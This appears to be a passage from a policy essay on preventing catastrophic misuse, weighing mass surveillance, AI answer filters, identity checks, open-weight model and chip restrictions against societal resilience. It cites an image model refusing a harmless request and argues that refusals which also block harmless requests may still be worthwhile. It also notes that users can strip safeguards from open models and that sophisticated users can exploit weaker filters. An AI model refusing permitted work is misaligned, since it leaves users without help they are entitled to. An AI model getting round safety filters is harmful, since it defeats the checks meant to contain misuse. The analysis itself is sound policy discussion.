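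Such a system would solve the problem of separate offices because it would track each person through every shop and workshop, so no one would have to match a seller's report with a gun licence. Bostrom calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and that it might save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

It would not solve the base-rate problem. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, officers would have to deal with about 8 million false alarms. They could clear many quickly by looking at the video, which is an advantage over a list of purchases.

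People would also tolerate more mistakes as the danger grew. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The single test in the invented example fails even that standard by a wide margin, because it flags a thousand innocent people for every plotter. The second check reduces that number to about 11, so a frightened public might accept mass imprisonment on evidence that is wrong more than nine times in ten.

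Bostrom doubts that a government that waited for a danger to appear would have time to build such a system, because building it would take years and a dangerous method could spread online within days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on the risk in that idea. A surveillance system might operate strictly within the law for years, yet be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool if the wrong people got hold of it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He also concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. Even without abuse, people who believe that everything they say is recorded may become more guarded and conventional.

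Abuse of the system could therefore do harm on the same scale as some of the disasters it is meant to prevent, and the harm could last much longer. Bostrom suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, and by releasing only the information that a particular decision needs. He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. However, the consent requirement would be weaker in a crisis, because that is when independent parties are most likely to consent to everything.

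Nielsen dislikes the Panopticon but asks whether someone could design surveillance that increases liberty. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance", which would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms and privacy at least as good as people have now. He uses "provably" to mean very strong safeguards in the real world, with mathematical proofs where they apply.

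He is hopeful because hardly anyone has tried. Past systems mostly served the regime that built them, had little outside oversight and faced no competition, so there are obvious improvements to make. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done individuals surprisingly little harm.

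The comparison offers limited reassurance because, as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple has no power of life and death over him. A system that stops catastrophes would need that power, or at least the power to have people arrested based on what it records. Nielsen leaves the design of safeguards for such a system to future work.

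## Restricting AI systems and the case for resilience

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can already monitor its users, because every request and answer passes through those computers. It can withhold an answer, close an account or decline to release the model. A government can intervene earlier by controlling the chips used to train models. Answers, accounts, models and chips are all components, as fertiliser and pocketknives are, and restricting any of them can fail for the same reasons.

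### Emails without their links

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Without the link or attachment, it is an ordinary message. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. The model that writes the email never receives the web page behind the link, so it can't distinguish fraud from marketing. Its developer could stop it from helping fraudsters only by making it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it.

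They extend the point to biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about general biology rather than weapons. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that an attack may consist of many tasks, none of them malicious alone, and that only the attacker knows how the tasks fit together. This is premise 1 applied to an AI system's answers instead of to materials.

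In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather.

A developer who tests one model before release learns what that model can do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each one seems safe by itself. No single developer can rule this out, since the other models may belong to its competitors.

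Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed sexual images of adults who had not consented too, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. Many developers block such images anyway, whether or not the adults consented, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worth the loss to other users, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. Refusals that also block harmless requests, because the model lacks context, can therefore still be worthwhile if ordinary users lose little. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

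The argument is weaker for a model that does a whole job. A request for one email reveals very little, but a request for a model like GPT-6 Astra to break into a network from start to finish reveals how the steps fit together. The full request still doesn't establish whether the network's owner has agreed, as owners do when they hire people to test their security.

### Refusing answers and checking users

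Developers can filter answers by subject, but filters sometimes block harmless requests. In 2023, according to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to picture Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Better filters make fewer such errors, but they can't verify a user's purpose. Evžen Wybitul points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that whether a developer removes knowledge from a model, trains it to refuse, or adds a separate filter, the only evidence of that purpose is what the user types, which may be false.

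Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests from one account to review and sometimes an actual attack to compare them with. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter misuse. Reviewing accounts is a combination control, since it responds to several answers given to the same user. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that companies published too little for anyone to judge how well it worked.

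Wybitul would also check who the user is. His system sorts a model's answers into risk categories and, before releasing an answer in a sensitive category, checks whether the user has the right credentials. In the simplest version there are two levels:

- Everyday questions and general programming need no verification.
- Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity need proof of affiliation, namely an institutional email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution.

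The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone. In borderline cases it would answer, and the company would keep extra records for later review.

Wybitul proposes building a small specialist module into the model to recognise sensitive answers. Developers would train a virology module, for example, only on advanced virology, and the model would have to activate it to answer questions on that subject well. The activation would trigger the identity check. A separate filter has to be fast, so it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and sophisticated users can exploit that gap. When Wybitul proposed the built-in module, nobody had shown that it works in large models.

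If it did work, legitimate researchers might get more help, because developers could refuse a few people without refusing everyone. Wybitul acknowledges that it would reduce privacy, add friction and make access unequal. A gifted amateur, or a start-up in a poor country, may have no institution to vouch for them. Affiliation is also better evidence of a person's job than of their intentions. The Arizona technician who stole radiography devices from his workplace would presumably have passed an employment check.

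Narayanan and Kapoor object to helping AI systems judge a user's intent by giving them more personal information, such as search history, because this creates new ways for that information to leak. Wybitul's design partly avoids this problem by having an outside company verify the user. But every version of the design assumes that the model stays on its developer's computers. People who download a model and run it themselves can skip the identity check.

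### Models anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an "open-weight" model publishes them, and can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often remove the safeguards that remain. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the safeguards on recent open models put up little resistance in testing. Websites can stop hosting a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix.

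Restricting release would also prevent many beneficial uses of open models. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its own safety research. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, also makes a political case for open models on behalf of activists resisting authoritarian governments.

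A country that restricted only its own developers would achieve little at present, because most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Afghanistan had the same difficulty when it banned a fertiliser that factories in Pakistan still made. China could impose its own restrictions, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks it has not decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July 2026 speech.

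That month, reports suggested that some American officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Such a ban would bind law-abiding companies, which are not the most likely source of a terrorist attack. Some people accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a ban to protect his business. He replied that Anthropic had never advocated one. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he considers it irrelevant whether that government publishes them.

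The value of keeping a model closed depends on how soon an open one matches it. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyberattacks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. These figures give conflicting evidence on whether open models are catching up, but all of them are under a year.

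In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) warns that a single number does not show which abilities lag. In AISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. But in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

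AISI also warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. If the lag does hold, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in 2027.

### Chips, uranium and precursors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare advanced AI chips to uranium and to the precursors of chemical weapons. They want governments to track chips, monitor shipments and use security features that reveal a chip's location, so that terrorists and small hostile states can't acquire many.

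Fissile material met all four conditions for an effective ban fairly well. Advanced chips meet them for one activity but not for another:

| Condition | Training a leading model | Running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Every route needs advanced chips | Yes, in large numbers | No, some models run on personal devices |
| Hard to make or replace | Yes, with production centred on Taiwan | Less and less |
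| Few legitimate users | Few companies work at this scale | No |
| Easy to detect | Mostly, because it takes large data centres | No |

The second column of answers matters because people can copy a model. Every new nuclear bomb needs its own uranium. A company needs many chips to train a model, but once it publishes the weights, others can use the model without repeating the training. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

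Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation over time. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model released in January 2026, five months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation to train, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the true ratio could be quite different. If the ratio is even roughly right, a limit on chips that would have kept a group from training GPT-5 might not have kept it from training a nearly equal model five months later.

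Some dangerous uses of AI do not need advanced chips. Anderljung and Hazell recount that in 2021 two researchers showed that a drug-discovery program could propose more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours on a 2015 laptop. Someone would still have to make one of the molecules, but controls on chips would not have stopped the researchers from finding them.

Chips resemble drug precursors more than uranium. They have a huge legitimate market, buyers return repeatedly, and smugglers can profit from a shortage. Chip controls may therefore work like the 1995 closure of the methamphetamine precursor supplier, which helped a great deal but only for a time. They can slow a group that wants to train its own leading model, but they do little to stop it from running a model that someone else has released.

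In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell's 2023 "misuse chain" is a way to compare these restrictions with later measures. It has three stages. Someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. At the first stage, a company can limit access to its model, and a government can limit access to the chemicals an attacker would combine with the model's advice. At the second, an email service can filter out phishing. At the third, courts can punish the culprit and officials can change the rules.

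Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene at the later stages, when people know what the attacker did with the model, but they note that early measures can make later ones work better with little burden on users. For instance, if a developer puts an invisible mark in the images its model makes, a social network can recognise and label them.

Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off between stopping misuse and losing use as a product of ratios:

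tradeoff = (*M* × *h*) / (*U* × *v*) × (*t* / *f*) × (*a* / *b*)

*M* is the number of misuses and *h* is the average harm of each. *U* is the number of legitimate uses and *v* is their average value. A measure affects a share *t* of the misuses and, by mistake, a share *f* of the legitimate uses. It reduces the harm of the affected misuses by a fraction *a* and the value of the affected legitimate uses by a fraction *b*. A result above 1 means the measure prevents more harm than the legitimate value it removes.

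Suppose that one request in a million is a misuse, and that it does as much harm as 100,000 ordinary requests do good. Misuse then does a tenth as much harm as ordinary use does good, so the first ratio is 0.1. A ban on all requests would prevent ten times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of misuses and 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests has a *t* / *f* of 900, so it prevents 0.1 × 900, or 90, times as much harm as good and is well worth having. Real detectors can be much worse. An early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26 per cent of it and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text, so its *t* / *f* was only about 3.

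If a misuse did as much harm as ten billion ordinary requests do good, even the complete ban would score 10,000 and pass easily. For catastrophes, therefore, the answer depends almost entirely on how often an attempt would succeed, which nobody has been able to measure. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI, saying that estimates of catastrophic risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. But a government that leaves models unrestricted is also relying on a guess about the risk.

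Later work has developed parts of this approach. Wybitul's identity checks are meant to raise *t* and lower *f*. Narayanan and Kapoor, with many collaborators, proposed counting only a release's "marginal risk", the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They judged this risk to be low for open models that find software flaws, and substantial for open models that make sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws dates from 2024, well before the jump in cyber capability that AISI measured in April 2026.

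*Superintelligence Strategy* adds a rule for deciding what to restrict. If a dual-use technology helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic, governments should limit its spread. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, whether to restrict it is debatable.

### One chokepoint or many defences

Much of the 2026 debate is about whether such restrictions can last. In an essay that year for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary regulation. Like Nielsen, they think AI lacks the physical bottleneck that made limits on nuclear weapons somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost. They add that rival states can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government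 would have to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, then do the same for the next powerful technology.

They also think such a policy is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that restriction would leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

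Relying on a single chokepoint can work, as the cockpit door shows. It is a weakness in AI because other ways to get a capable model become available within months.

Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack, limit its damage and recover. Their main example is computer security. Companies dealt with worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, rather than by restricting access to the internet. Automated programs have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited most from these programs, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to have similar help with AI.

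The defences Kapoor and Narayanan list for biology include screening DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which are also restrictions. They disagree with supporters of AI controls more about which components to restrict than about whether to restrict any. They prefer to restrict physical components, which an attacker needs with or without AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply in *Superintelligence Strategy* that some attacks favour the attacker however hard defenders work. A new virus can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and many old viruses still have no cure. Power and water systems may run outdated software for years or decades because operators can't interrupt the service or the software's maker has closed. An attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have failed to repair. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concede that software with frequent updates, such as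 the Chrome browser, is more resilient.

Even frequent updates can arrive too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the speed of attack. It also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, because the model was already public and the obvious remedy is to deliver updates sooner.

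The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar exchange. Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used one to help defend itself during a security breach. He says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

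Supporters of restriction can argue that even a temporary delay is useful. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defence.

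The value of the time depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new closed model reveals 1,000 serious flaws, and an equally capable open model follows either four or seven months later. The table shows how many flaws attackers could still use.

| Share of remaining flaws that defenders repair each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 522 | 321 |
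| 2 per cent | 922 | 868 |

Three more months of delay lets the faster defenders remove 201 flaws, but the slower ones only 54. If the slower defenders sped up their repairs to 15 per cent a month, they would remove 400 flaws in the original four months, with no extra delay. Delay and resilience therefore support each other, and delay helps organisations like the hospitals Papadatos worries about least, unless somebody also helps them make repairs faster.

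The calculation fits software better than disease. People who repair software usually know where to look for a flaw, and once repaired it stays repaired. A government with seven months' warning of a new biological capability would not know which pathogen to expect, and it could hardly develop treatments for every possible one. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology, particularly for harms on Bostrom's scale, where nobody can count on recovering from the first attack.

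Resilience also has drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI Snake Oil* that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, everyone now has to judge whether a realistic video is genuine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also accept that spreading capable models widely, a form of resilience meant to stop any one company or government from controlling them all, could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

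Kapoor and Narayanan's account of why governments neglect resilience weakens the case for both restricting AI and building resilience. Resilience takes laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the American government is not known for being good at these. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can often act alone. If they are right, governments are more likely to impose the delay than to use the time to build resilience.
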